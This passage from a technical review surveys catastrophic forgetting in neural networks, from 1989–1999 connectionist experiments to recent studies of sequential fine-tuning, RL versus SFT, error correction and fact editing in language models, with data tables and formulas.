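| Hidden units sharpened | Cycles to relearn an old association |
|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary backpropagation) | 330 |
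| 1 | 81 |
| 2 | 53 |
| 3 | 175 |
| 4 | 326 |
| 5 | 346 |

French tentatively proposed sharpening the smallest number of units that gives enough combinations for all the items, and the best result fits this rule. With eight hidden units, there are only 8 ways to choose one unit, too few for eleven items, but 28 ways to choose two.

But the table shows how quickly the network relearned an old association, so a low figure does not mean that the network had kept it. When French first retested an old association, the result was always bad, and at least one output unit was almost always wrong by more than 0.95 on a scale from 0 to 1. Sharpening made the damage easier to repair but did not prevent it.

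Sharpening also failed on large data sets. In *Catastrophic interference in connectionist networks*, a summary of a 1993 workshop, French explained that limiting patterns to a few active units gives the network too few distinct patterns. He had moved on to a method that uses a second network to keep the patterns far apart without this limit. He also said that forgetting is worst when high overlap coincides with a large error on the new item. The overlap is the kernel in the first-order formula, and the error on the new item is its error term.

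Researchers disagreed about whether reducing overlap harms generalisation. French had expected that it would, but at the workshop Stephan Lewandowsky reported simulations in which sharpening reduced interference without worsening generalisation. Generalisation did suffer in models that reduced overlap by making each hidden unit respond to a narrower range of inputs. French wrote in his 1999 review, however, that in highly structured domains such as language, sparse patterns reduced forgetting but made networks worse at handling new examples and at telling items apart.

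### Changing the input code

Lewandowsky and Li (1995) tried to remove the overlap at the input instead. In the usual code, an input unit is 1 when a feature is present and 0 when it is absent. They replaced the 0 with −1.

The patterns (1, 1, 0, 0) and (1, 0, 1, 0) have an inner product of 1 and a cosine of 0.5. In the new code they become (1, 1, −1, −1) and (1, −1, 1, −1), whose inner product is 1 − 1 − 1 + 1 = 0. They are now orthogonal, so in a linear model a training step on one would not change the output for the other. Two long random patterns with half of their features present have a cosine of about 0.5 in the old code and about 0 in the new one.

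Lewandowsky told the workshop that this change significantly reduced catastrophic interference. However, it does little for items that really are alike. For 1 + 5 and 2 + 5 in the arithmetic network, 26 of the 28 input units agree, so the cosine in the new code is (26 − 2) / 28 = 0.86, the same as before. French adds in his review that nobody had a general method for finding orthogonal codes. Developers of language models have even less freedom to choose such codes, because two requests that share most of their words will produce similar inputs.

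### Networks that already know something

All of these networks started from random weights. In *Catastrophic Interference Is Eliminated in Pretrained Networks* (1993), McRae and Hetherington objected that people do not learn this way, since they bring a great deal of earlier knowledge to any new task.

McRae and Hetherington first trained a network on a large random sample of items from a domain with regular patterns, such as the spelling and pronunciation of English words. They then taught it more items from that domain in sequence. The pretrained network hardly forgot the earlier items, while a network without pretraining forgot them catastrophically. When Hetherington presented the method at a workshop, he measured forgetting by savings, so that result concerns how quickly the network relearned old items.

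There are two compatible explanations of why pretraining worked, one for each factor in the formula. According to French's review, a network that has learned the regularities of a domain already handles most new items nearly correctly, which makes the error small. According to the workshop summary, pretraining led the network to represent new items with less overlap, which makes the kernel small.

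The first explanation holds only when new items follow the old regularities, and corrections often do not. Hetherington and Seidenberg give an example from a much larger network that had learned to pronounce 2,897 English words. They trained it on "pint" 20 times in a row, and its error on "tint" rose. The two words differ by one letter, but "pint" breaks the usual rule for pronouncing the ending. So even a network with plenty of relevant knowledge can lose accuracy on a regular item when it learns an exception. McClelland later warned that rapidly learning information inconsistent with earlier knowledge can cause catastrophic interference.

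### From small networks to language models

The early experiments showed that a network can forget what it learned first even when some setting of its weights fits both the old and new data, a point that does not depend on the network's size. McCloskey and Cohen's network could learn both word lists together, but it forgot the first when it learned them in sequence, as in the two-weight model.

The figures from 1989 don't predict how much a language model will forget. The arithmetic network had 2,600 connections, and Llama-3.1-8B has about three million times as many weights. Comparing 13 hidden units with 50 can't show the effect of a difference that large. Language models also begin each correction after extensive pretraining, which made a great difference even in small networks. Ramasesh, Lewkowycz and Dyer (2022), in *Effect of Model and Pretraining Scale on Catastrophic Forgetting in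 Neural Networks*, found that large pretrained networks resist forgetting much better than networks that start from random weights. Hetherington and Seidenberg warned in 1989 that nobody could derive general principles from toy problems, including their own.

The word lists were also arbitrary by design. A nonsense syllable gives no hint of which adjective is paired with it, so earlier learning can't help. The closest modern equivalent is a correction that teaches an isolated fact, such as the invented names and labels in Su and Zhang's experiments. A correction to a general habit, such as a way of reasoning or a tone of voice, has much more in common with what the model has already learned.

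Finally, McCloskey and Cohen removed all the old items except the two sums that were in both sets. Hetherington and Seidenberg argued that schools do not teach arithmetic like that, because exercises on new sums usually include some old ones. They trained their network in five stages that gradually introduced the twos, threes, fours and fives while phasing out the earlier sets. This is a form of rehearsal, which other researchers of the period also found to reduce forgetting. The network still got 91% of the ones facts right after 2,730 trials on other sums without them. When the sets were trained strictly separately, that figure had fallen to 18% after five passes through the twos facts. The gradual schedule also taught the network a wider range of sums, so some of its advantage may have come from better general knowledge of addition.

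## Experiments on language models trained on one task after another

Researchers now test language models much as McCloskey and Cohen tested their small networks. They choose a fixed list of tasks, fine-tune the model on one task per round, and retest it on every earlier task after every round. Most studies also retest abilities that the model had before the first round, such as school maths, to see how much the whole sequence weakens them.

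### A sequence of eight tasks

In *TRACE*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) built a sequence of eight tasks with 5,000 training examples each. The model learns, in order, to judge the stance of Chinese social media posts, classify central bank statements, summarise council meetings, complete Python code, answer school science questions, solve two kinds of arithmetic problem, and simplify German news articles. They tested five chat models with 7 or 13 billion weights.

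With ordinary fine-tuning of all the weights, backward transfer over the eight rounds ranged from −5.9 to −15.4 points. These averages hide some strange swings. Here are the scores of Llama-2-7B-Chat, out of 100:

| Task | Just after its own round | After the science round (5th) | After the first arithmetic round (6th) | After all eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese posts | 50.0 | 43.5 | 44.2 | 45.4 |
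| Central bank statements | 73.5 | 0 | 59.5 | 60.9 |
| Council meetings | 52.3 | 43.3 | 44.6 | 45.7 |
| Python code | 58.0 | 45.9 | 50.9 | 51.2 |

After the science round, the model got every central bank question wrong. One round of arithmetic training restored most of its score, although the arithmetic had nothing to do with central banks. The other four models also fell to 3% or less after the science round, and three of them were back above 60% a round later.

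The marking probably explains this. *SAE-FD* (2026), which still uses TRACE, notes that the official marking accepts an answer to the central bank task only if the whole output matches the reference exactly. The science answers in TRACE include an explanation, so a model that has just learned to explain its answers could pick the right category on the central bank task and still score zero. If the sequence had stopped after the science task, backward transfer for this model would have been −25 points instead of −8.

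The largest losses in general ability were in maths. The five models began with scores of 24 to 43% on GSM8K, a benchmark of school-level maths, and ended with 2 to 4%. Llama-2-13B-Chat fell furthest, from 43.1% to 2.1%. (The starting score is from the paper's results table, but its abstract gives 28.8%.) The same model fell from 49.7% to 19.5% on a set of hard reasoning tasks and from 54.6% to 41.9% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. But all five models got better at answering questions in several languages, perhaps because the training sequence included Chinese and German.

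Wang and colleagues also tried replay, mixing in 10% of the earlier data and some general examples of good answers. Backward transfer became slightly positive for every model, but scores on GSM8K, a school maths benchmark, still ended between 3 and 8%. Replay protected the tasks whose examples it repeated but did little for maths, which suggests that developers who replay old corrections can't assume the model's other abilities will be protected.

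### Forgetting in released models

Harmon and colleagues looked at what happens in practice. They compared almost 30 released models with the versions from which their developers had started, using 12 public benchmarks. They counted flips on individual questions and adjusted the counts for lucky guesses. This table gives some of their results, as percentages of all the questions in each category:

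| Training and resulting model | Forgotten, overall | Gained, overall | Forgotten, culture | Forgotten, maths | Gained, maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Further pretraining on code (Qwen2.5-Coder-7B) | 7.6 | 6.2 | 10.9 | 7.4 | 3.2 |
| Instruction tuning (Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct) | 8.2 | 11.0 | 16.5 | 4.2 | 19.0 |
| Instruction tuning (Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct) | 10.8 | 11.4 | 25.3 | 7.3 | 19.3 |
| Reasoning training (R1-Distill-Llama-8B) | 9.3 | 15.4 | 29.0 | 3.3 | 35.0 |
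| Reasoning training on a broad mix (OpenThinker3-7B) | 8.4 | 9.7 | 16.4 | 4.1 | 14.7 |
| Reasoning training on code (Nemotron Code Reasoning 7B) | 17.7 | 6.7 | 21.8 | 16.6 | 10.4 |
| Training on maths (OpenMath2-8B) | 28.8 | 4.2 | 49.9 | 17.1 | 6.9 |

(Instruction tuning teaches a model to follow requests instead of merely continuing a text.)

Harmon and colleagues describe most of this forgetting as low to moderate. The models made large gains in maths and logic, and their worst losses were usually in culture and general knowledge. R1-Distill-Llama-8B, for example, went from wrong to right on 28.9% of the logic questions and from right to wrong on only 4.8%. But many of the gains probably came from following the prompt better, not from learning anything new.

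The losses in culture are weak evidence about culture in general, because that category contains only two sets of questions, one about sports and one about film recommendations. The general knowledge category is also mixed, since it includes a test of counting objects.

Harmon and colleagues then tried to undo the forgetting by merging models, which means taking a weighted average of the weights before and after training:

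merged weights = α × (weights before) + (1 − α) × (weights after)

Merging did not reliably help. Mixing even a little of the older model into Qwen2.5-Coder made it worse. A merged version of OpenThinker3 often repeated words or phrases without giving an answer. Merging worked slightly better for an earlier OpenThinker model, which improved a little overall but still forgot some answers. Harmon and colleagues note that they merged only two versions at a time, while earlier studies often merged eight or more. They add that their two versions may have been too different to merge well.

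### Why the benchmark and the released models disagree

How much a model forgets seems to depend heavily on the breadth of each training round. A TRACE round contains one task with one style of answer, while developers often train on a mixture. Nemotron Code Reasoning, which was trained on code, forgot about twice as much as OpenThinker3, which was trained on a broad mix, although both started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. A narrow round can even damage the subject it teaches, as with OpenMath2, which forgot how to answer more maths questions than it learned to answer.

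Some of this is a change in how the models answer. Harmon and colleagues found that the code models sometimes gave a number when the test asked for the letter of an option. TRACE has a similar problem with arithmetic, because its training answers are bare numbers with no working. A model that has learned to answer this way is likely to do badly on GSM8K, where it needs to reason through several steps. When Wang and colleagues used GPT-4 to add reasoning to the training answers, the final GSM8K score was 12.7 points higher than with ordinary sequential training. (They used 500 examples per task for this method instead of 5,000, so shorter training may explain part of the improvement.)

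The learning rate and the number of passes through the data also affect forgetting. Wang and colleagues kept the rate constant and trained for up to five passes on most tasks. Harmon and colleagues couldn't isolate the effect of either, because they compared finished models that differed in many ways. Developers can discard a training run that does too much damage, so a sample of released models probably leaves out some of the worst forgetting.

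The two studies also measure different things. TRACE tracks how well a model retains what it learned in each round through all the later rounds. Harmon and colleagues compare a model before and after a stage of training, which shows what the model forgot during that stage but not whether it retained what it learned there after the next one. Their results are good evidence that developers can train a model further without destroying its general knowledge, but weaker evidence that a correction will last.

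### Reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning

Harmon and colleagues found that RL and SFT caused similar amounts of forgetting, but the models they compared also differed in their data, starting points and developers. Controlled experiments have found that the two methods cause different amounts of forgetting.

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct separately on maths, chemistry questions and the use of software tools, and trained a robot model to pick up a can. For each task, they used the same prompts for supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and reinforcement learning (RL). For maths and chemistry, SFT used answers written by stronger models. RL rewarded the model's own answers for being correct and had no explicit penalty for moving away from the starting model.

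Shenfeld and colleagues trained dozens of models with different settings so that they could compare RL and SFT at equal scores on the new task. Scores on six older benchmarks hardly changed as models learned with RL, but fell substantially with SFT. In maths, even a small improvement on the new task with SFT came with a sharp loss on other tasks.

The researchers explain this with the KL divergence between the starting model and the trained one. For a given question, it is

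KL(start ‖ trained) = sum over all answers y of start(y) × log(start(y) / trained(y))

where start(y) and trained(y) are the probabilities that the two models give to answer y. The KL divergence is zero if the models agree completely. It becomes large when training makes answers very unlikely that the starting model often gave. Shenfeld and colleagues average it over questions from the new task, so a developer can calculate it without any old data.

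They tested this measure most thoroughly on a small network that had learned to recognise digits and items of clothing. They fine-tuned it to say whether a digit was odd or even, counting any digit of the right parity as a correct answer, and measured how much it forgot about clothing. A curve based on the KL divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, while measures of how far the weights had moved explained only 34 to 58%. This fits the first-order formula, in which the direction of a weight change matters as well as its size. In the language models, the KL divergence explained 71% of the variation.

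### Why training on a model's own answers changes it less

Suppose a question has two right answers. The starting model gives the first with probability 0.3, the second with probability 0.1, and a wrong answer with probability 0.6. In the ideal case, RL removes the wrong answers and keeps the ratio between the right ones, ending at probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25. SFT on examples that always use the second answer ends at 0 and 1.

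Both models are now always right, but they have moved by different amounts. With the trained model first in the KL divergence, the distance is log(1/0.4) = 0.92 for RL, which is the minimum for any model that is always right, and log(1/0.1) = 2.30 for SFT.

Shenfeld and colleagues prove that RL with a right-or-wrong reward converges to the solution closest to the starting model in KL divergence, under idealised conditions that neural networks don't generally meet. The trained model comes first in the proof's KL divergence, while the starting model comes first in the version that best predicts forgetting. But in the small network, the two orderings predicted forgetting almost equally well.

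In these experiments, forgetting seemed to depend more on the answers used for training than on the training method. When Shenfeld and colleagues used SFT to train the small network on labels that kept it as close as possible to its starting point, it forgot even less than with RL. SFT on answers from a model already trained with RL did about as well as RL. On the chemistry task, methods that trained the model on its own answers caused less forgetting than methods that used fixed answers, whether or not they also penalised wrong answers.

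### Independent tests

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, compared the two methods on Llama and Qwen models with up to 8 billion weights. They trained each model on one task and measured its average loss on the others, along with a maths benchmark and two safety tests. These are the results for the larger models, in percentage points:

| Model and new task | SFT: gain | SFT: loss elsewhere | RL: gain | RL: loss elsewhere |
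|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, following instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, general knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, arithmetic | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, following instructions | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, general knowledge | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, arithmetic | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

A negative loss means a small improvement. SFT improved instruction following more than RL did, so part of its extra forgetting there may come from learning more. In arithmetic, RL produced more learning and less forgetting.

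Chen and colleagues agree that training on the model's own answers is the main reason. RL often includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model, but removing it made little difference in most cases. The model still forgot a lot when they used SFT on correct answers that the starting model had written. It forgot little or nothing when they collected fresh answers from the current model before each pass through the data.

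The KL explanation does not easily account for that result. Correct answers sampled from the starting model follow the distribution that the proof identifies as closest to that model, so one might expect SFT on them to cause little forgetting. A finite set of answers and a high learning rate could still move the model further from where it started. But Chen and colleagues also found that KL divergence and forgetting were not always linked in their experiments.

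*Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) tested the link between KL divergence and forgetting again on two models with 7 and 8 billion weights. A larger KL divergence went with more forgetting on one data set, but on another it often went with less forgetting of how to follow instructions. Each comparison had only six data points, so this is weak evidence against the link, but it is enough to doubt that developers can judge how much a model has forgotten from KL divergence alone.

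Correct training answers can also cause forgetting for other reasons. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) shows in a simple mathematical model that a model trained with SFT also learns the style of the answers, which can shift the boundary between right and wrong answers on old tasks. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) treats a model as a mixture of old and new behaviour. If SFT uses only new examples, the best solution gives the old behaviour no weight. If old examples make up 10% of the data, the old behaviour keeps a weight of 10%. RL preserves the old behaviour much better in this analysis, but the analysis assumes that RL's target explicitly includes it.

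### Forgetting within a single run of RL

RL can also make a model forget what it learned earlier in the same run. In GRPO, the RL method that most of these experiments use, the model writes several answers to each question, and training compares each answer's reward with the group's average. If every answer is right, all the differences are zero and the question has no effect on the weights. Other questions continue to change the weights, so the model can forget how to answer this one. Something similar happened to the sum 2 + 1 in McCloskey and Cohen's network.

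Shen, Milani and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training*, separated the effect of this changing stream of examples from the rest of RL. They saved the successful answers from several RL runs and used them for SFT, once in their original order and once shuffled. The original order caused more forgetting in all six combinations of model and subject. For Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on coding problems, a question's final score was on average 12.4 points below its best score with the original order and 4.3 points below with the shuffled order.

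This fits the results for linear models, where a random order limits forgetting. A developer can't shuffle answers that the model has not written yet, but can replay earlier ones. In the SFT experiment, replay reduced the loss in all six cases, by 0.8 to 6.9 points. Shen and colleagues found that replaying old successes also reduced forgetting in RL. RL therefore seems to protect the abilities a model had before the run better than SFT does, but the model may still forget some of what it learns during the run.

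### Learning rates

In language models, a lower learning rate usually reduces forgetting, but the model may then fail to learn the new task. Chen and colleagues found this trade-off with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), even when they increased training from two passes over the data to ten.

Prashant, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates*, tried lowering the rate only when the risk of forgetting is high. They start from a limit on how much one step can increase the loss on old tasks:

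increase in old loss ≤ C₁ × η × √L + C₂ × η² × L

Here η is the learning rate, L is the loss on the current batch of training examples, and C₁ and C₂ are constants. The limit holds because a small step can change an old answer only in proportion to η and the length of the gradient, which is at most a constant times √L. The steps with the greatest risk of forgetting are therefore likely to be those with a high loss, which usually come early in training.

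FINCH keeps the main term of the limit constant by making the learning rate η proportional to 1/√L, where L is the loss. The learning rate at a loss of 4 is therefore half the rate at a loss of 1. In practice, FINCH uses a running average of the loss and sets a maximum learning rate.

Prashant and colleagues tested it on Qwen3-4B and Llama-3-8B with three new tasks: learning facts about invented authors, answering chemistry questions and following instructions in Galician. In the first task, Qwen gave these results:

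| Training of Qwen3-4B | Accuracy on the new facts | Average change on four older benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.5% | 0 |
| Ordinary SFT | 83.5% | −9.6 points |
| SFT with a small learning rate | 65.8% | −1.5 points |
| FINCH | 83.3% | +0.1 points |

The average changes for all six combinations of model and task add up to a loss of 61.9 points with ordinary SFT and 3.9 points with FINCH. Prashant and colleagues derive their reported 93% average reduction from these totals. Gains on one benchmark can cancel losses on another in the totals, so FINCH did not necessarily preserve 93% of the answers that ordinary SFT forgot. After Qwen learned the new facts with FINCH, its confidence was still less well calibrated than before, though the decline was smaller than with ordinary SFT.

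FINCH could suit corrections, because a model that gives the wrong answer often has a high loss on the right one. But Prashant and colleagues trained each model for only one round per task, so their results do not show whether FINCH would protect a correction through several later rounds.

### Skills, knowledge and corrections

Nearly all of these experiments measure skills and knowledge, and few measure behaviour that an earlier round of training corrected. The difference could matter because pretraining gives a model many examples of arithmetic, for instance, while a correction may depend on a few hundred examples from one short round.

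The safety results bear more directly on the question, but they are mixed. Wang and colleagues used GPT-4 to compare answers to prompts about hateful speech from before and after the eight TRACE rounds, and it rated most pairs as ties. Harmon and colleagues found that OpenMath2 forgot 19.5% of the questions in their safety and truthfulness category, while OpenThinker2, a larger model trained on a broader mix, forgot 3.3%. But many of those questions are about ethics or common misconceptions, and answering them correctly does not require refusing a dangerous request. Chen and colleagues did test harmful requests, but their main results average these tests with the other benchmarks.

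## Experiments that correct single errors one after another

Developers who patch a deployed model are often correcting individual wrong answers that users report one after another, rather than teaching the model a whole task. Several groups have simulated this by training a model on its own mistakes and then retesting it on what it had previously got right.

### A model that trains on its own errors

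In *On Continual Model Refinement in Out-of-Distribution Data Streams*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2022) called this problem continual model refinement. They first trained BART-base, a small language model, on SQuAD, a standard set of questions about short passages. They then gave it 100 batches of 64 questions. The share of SQuAD questions shrank by a tenth with each batch, and a changing mixture of questions from other data sets replaced them. After each batch, the researchers trained the model only on the questions it had just got wrong.

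They used five measures:

- the share of errors that the model gets right immediately after training on them
- accuracy on the original SQuAD data
- accuracy on all the questions from earlier batches
- the share of questions that the model gets right when it first meets them
- accuracy on unseen questions from the same sources as the stream

Plain fine-tuning fixed 97% of errors immediately, but many of the answers did not last. These are some of the scores at the end of the stream:

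| Method | Earlier questions right | SQuAD questions right | Right when first met |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 36.1% | 80.3% | 35.4% |
| Plain fine-tuning | 77.7% | 66.2% | 53.5% |
| Penalty on moving the weights | 83.6% | 71.1% | 54.5% |
| Random replay | 86.5% | 78.1% | 55.3% |
| Replay of the worst-affected examples | 90.4% | 79.5% | 55.9% |

The last method makes a trial update on the new errors and checks which stored examples that update harms most. Both kinds of replay draw on past errors as well as the original data.

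With plain fine-tuning, the model answered 53.5% of the questions correctly on the first attempt, and training immediately fixed about 97% of the rest. It had therefore answered nearly 99% of the questions correctly at some point, but by the end it answered only 77.7% correctly, a loss of roughly 21 points. Accuracy on earlier questions covers both corrected answers and answers that were right from the start, so it does not show which of them the model lost. The share of corrections lost could be anywhere from zero, if all the lost answers had been right from the start, to almost half, if all of them were corrections.

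Lin and colleagues also trained the original model on all of its errors together, along with some of the SQuAD data. It then correctly answered 93.8% of the stream's questions and 83.8% of the SQuAD questions. So a network of this size could fit nearly all the corrections without losing its original ability, and much of the loss came from learning them in sequence.

### Earlier corrections and older answers

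Xisen Jin and Xiang Ren measured the two kinds of loss separately in *What Will My Model Forget?*. They corrected errors that Google's FLAN-T5 models had made on MMLU, one at a time, with 30 training steps for each. At the end they retested all the corrections, along with 3,600 examples from 36 older tasks. More than 95% of the corrections had worked at first. These are the results with LoRA:

| Model and replay | Corrections still right at the end | Relative fall in score on older examples |
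|---|---|---|
| 780 million weights, none | 67.4% | 5.5% |
| 780 million weights, random | 71.7% | 3.3% |
| 780 million weights, targeted | 73.9% | 0.3% |
| 3 billion weights, none | 78.3% | 4.4% |
| 3 billion weights, random | 80.0% | 1.9% |
| 3 billion weights, targeted | 83.3% | 0.1% |

Targeted replay repeats the older examples that a forecasting model expects the correction to break. In the smaller model it almost eliminated the fall on older examples, but about a quarter of the corrections still failed. The replayed examples all came from the older tasks, so nothing in the training directly protected the earlier corrections. (The smaller model's scores for corrections are all multiples of 1/46. The sequence may therefore have had only 46 corrections, in which case targeted replay saved three more than no replay.)

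The learning rate affected both kinds of loss. When Jin and Ren trained all the weights of the smaller model at a rate of 0.00001, 82.6% of the corrections survived and the score on older examples fell by 3.3%. At ten times that rate, 50.7% survived and the score fell by 24.9%. At a fifth of the first rate, 81.1% survived and the score fell by 1.8%.

A single correction to FLAN-T5 lowered the score on older examples by less than 0.15%, but between 1% and 10% of older examples flipped from right to wrong across the study's set-ups. Flips from wrong to right must have offset most of these losses.

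### Forecasting which answers a correction will break

The broken examples often have no obvious connection to the correction. In one case, Jin and Ren corrected an answer about research methods in public relations. The model then wrongly labeled two questions about losing weight quickly as non-duplicates.

They traced this to the model's logits, which are the raw scores that it converts into probabilities. The correction lowered the logits of "not" and "duplicates" by 3.38 and 3.78 on the public relations question. This had no effect on the answer there because both words were already very improbable. About a tenth of the change carried over to the question about duplicates, where the two words were the leading candidates:

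| First word of the answer | Logit before | Logit after |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicates | −2.23 | −2.63 |
| Not | −2.30 | −2.56 |

"Duplicates" had led by 0.07 and now trailed by 0.07, so the answer flipped. A larger margin would have survived the same change.

Jin and Ren tried to predict such flips without retesting every older example. Their simplest method counts how often past corrections have broken each example and predicts that the most frequently broken ones will break again. Another method learns to compare the correction with the older example and adds the result to the count. They scored both with F1, which combines the share of real flips a method finds with the share of its predicted flips that occur, on a scale from 0 to 100.

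When all the weights were trained, the simple count scored 48.4 on the smaller FLAN-T5 and the more complex method scored 51.5. On BART0, another language model, the scores were 55.8 and 67.2. So on FLAN-T5, most of the success came from identifying which examples were fragile, whatever the correction was about.

The forecasts became less reliable as corrections accumulated. In a longer sequence, the complex method's F1 fell from 40.0 after 10 corrections to 12.4 after 200. It had been trained on corrections to the original model, but the model it was forecasting kept changing and forgetting more. Adding up the forecasts from all earlier corrections raised the final F1 to 23.4.

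### A table of damage with a simple pattern

In *Demystifying Language Model Forgetting with Low-rank Example Associations* (2024, published at NeurIPS in 2025), Jin and Ren examined how regular this forgetting is. They made a table with one row for each thing the model learned and one column for each older example. Each cell shows how much the older example's loss increased after the model learned the item in that row.

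Suppose that the damage depends on only two things, the strength of the correction and the fragility of the old answer, and that each cell is their product. Here is an invented example:

| | Old answer P (fragility 1) | Old answer Q (fragility 2) | Old answer R (fragility 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correction 1 (strength 1) | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Correction 2 (strength 3) | 3 | 6 | 12 |
| Correction 3 (strength unknown) | 2 | ? | ? |

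The first two rows show that Q always degrades twice as much as P, and R four times as much. After the third correction, a developer needs to test only P. The result of 2 means the correction has strength 2, so the missing values are 4 for Q and 8 for R.

This table has rank one. A rank-two table is the sum of two such tables, and a rank-three table is the sum of three. The extra tables can represent damage that depends on the pairing of correction and question, such as when corrections that teach short answers mostly harm questions that need long ones. A table is close to low-rank if the sum of a few rank-one tables nearly matches it.

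The study's largest table covered 85 new tasks and 141,876 older pieces of text, or about 12 million cells. For the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo models, a rank-one table explained more than half of the variation in forgetting, and a rank-three table explained at least 69%. A rank-three table of this size can be stored as about 426,000 numbers, less than 4% of the number of cells.

Much of the forgetting caused by new training can be predicted from past forgetting and a few tests. After each new task, Jin and Ren measured forgetting on 30 older examples and combined the results with records from earlier tasks to predict forgetting on the rest. For OLMo-7B-Instruct, their best method reached an F1 of 58.2 when predicting which right answers would become wrong, compared with 6.4 for random guessing. A simpler method, which adds one number for the task and one for the example, reached 55.8.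 On new kinds of task, these methods all scored only about 43 to 44.

By contrast, the similarity between a new task and an older example hardly helped predict forgetting. On OLMo-1B, the correlation between forgetting and the inner product of the two gradients was only 0.06. Replacing the new task's gradient with the actual change in the weights did no better, with a correlation of −0.003. This second measure should work according to the first-order formula, but the formula assumes a small change, and most of these models trained for 1,000 steps. The researchers also compressed the gradients to save storage, which adds some error.

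There are three reasons for caution in applying the result to repairs:

- Each row represents a whole task, not the correction of a single error. The success of simple counting in the 2024 study suggests a similar pattern for single corrections, but it did not test the rank of the table.
- Jin and Ren started every row from the same original model, so the table does not show how one correction changes the damage from the next.
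- Newer models had less regular tables. Rank three explained more than 88% of the variation for the older Pythia and MPT models, but only about 65% for OLMo2.

Replaying the examples marked as fragile in the table reduced forgetting of the older text more than random replay did, but it did not prevent all of the damage. When Jin and Ren trained OLMo-7B-Instruct on four other tasks, its average score on an instruction-following test fell from 39.9 to 21.0 without replay and to 21.1 with targeted replay.

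### Editing facts directly

Some researchers calculate a change to the weights instead of fine-tuning. An edit makes a model give a new answer to one factual prompt, such as "The president of the United States is". Ideally, the model also gives the new answer to reworded versions of the prompt, and its answers about other subjects stay the same.

The best-known methods treat part of the network as a memory that turns a key into a value. The key k is the pattern of activations that the subject's name produces, and a matrix of weights W turns it into the value Wk, which influences the answer. An editor searches for a value v that produces the new answer, then changes W so that k leads to v. In ROME, a method that makes one edit at a time in one layer, the effect on any other key k′ is

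change in value for k′ = (v − Wk) × overlap(k, k′) / overlap(k, k)

The overlap is an inner product that gives less weight to directions that the model already uses heavily. As in the first-order formula for training, an error is multiplied by an overlap. If k′ belongs to an earlier edit, the new edit leaves the earlier one unchanged only if the two keys do not overlap.

### Slow decline and sudden collapse

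Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting*, edited GPT2-XL (1.5 billion weights) and GPT-J (6 billion) many times in a row. They used false statements, so each edit had to overcome what the model had already learned. They retested the earlier edits after every ten new ones, and separately tested the models on four language tasks, such as judging whether a review is positive.

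At first, almost every ROME edit worked, but the models slowly forgot earlier edits and got worse at the other tasks. Then a single edit caused a collapse. The model lost nearly all its earlier edits and failed the other tasks, and new edits no longer worked. After one collapse, GPT-J completed a sentence about a television programme by repeating "CBS" dozens of times.

| Method | Model | Edits before the collapse |
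|---|---|---|
| ROME | Both | About 100 to 1,000, depending on the facts |
| MEMIT | GPT-J | About 1,400 |
| MEMIT | GPT2-XL | About 4,000 |

MEMIT spreads each edit over several layers, and it caused models to forget roughly a third as many earlier edits as ROME did. Models also collapsed for different reasons under the two methods. With ROME, the edit that triggered the collapse disabled the model even when Gupta and colleagues applied it before any other edit. On average, such edits moved the weights about 400 times as far as normal ones. With MEMIT, the edit just before the collapse did not disable the model on its own, so the damage must have built up over the sequence.

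The models did not always lose earlier edits and other abilities together. GPT-J kept its performance on the four tasks through most of the MEMIT sequence while gradually forgetting earlier edits. GPT2-XL lost the ability to recognise paraphrases long before its collapse. Retesting only the edits, or only the tasks, would have missed one of these failures.

Part of ROME's problem was its software. *Rebuilding ROME* (2024) traced the sudden collapses to the original code, and a corrected version made 5,000 edits to GPT-J without a collapse. *Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing* (2024) tested another repair on the facts that had caused collapses. The edits worked only after the researchers put random text in front of each test prompt. GPT-J then gave the new answer to all the original prompts but to only 33% of reworded ones.

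### Longer sequences since 2025

Newer methods have made much longer sequences possible. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, start from the observation that making thousands of edits together does far less damage than making them one by one. They derive a sequential update that gives the same result as editing all the facts together:

new W = W + (v − Wk) × kᵀA⁻¹

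Here kᵀ is the key written as a row, and A is a matrix that summarises the keys of all the edits so far and a sample of the model's original knowledge. This version gives every edit a weight of 1. A keeps each new edit away from directions that earlier edits depend on, much as orthogonal gradient descent does. Its size doesn't grow with the number of edits.

Liu and colleagues also derive limits on how large the weights can become. The limit grows in proportion to the number of edits for methods that ignore earlier edits, grows with the logarithm of that number for methods that only partly allow for them, and is constant for the new update. In their experiments, methods that ignore earlier edits usually failed after a few hundred edits, and methods that partly allow for them could fail after a few thousand.

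They made 10,000 separate edits to Qwen3-8B with the new update. These are the results on the same set of false statements that Gupta and colleagues used:

| | After 1,000 edits | After 5,000 | After 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New answer on the original prompt | 98.8% | 95.7% | 91.3% |
| New answer on a reworded prompt | 54.4% | 51.6% | 49.0% |
| Original answer kept on unrelated prompts | 11.3% | 9.9% | 8.8% |
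| MMLU | 72.5% | 72.5% | 70.5% |

Both the edits and the general knowledge held up well, but only about half of the edits worked on reworded prompts. The third row is harder to interpret because an unedited model would score 100% on the metric as described. Either the first 1,000 edits changed most unrelated answers, or the scoring was stricter than the description. The near-constant MMLU score makes widespread damage less likely but does not rule it out. The mathematical equivalence is exact only for one layer or for layers with independent targets.

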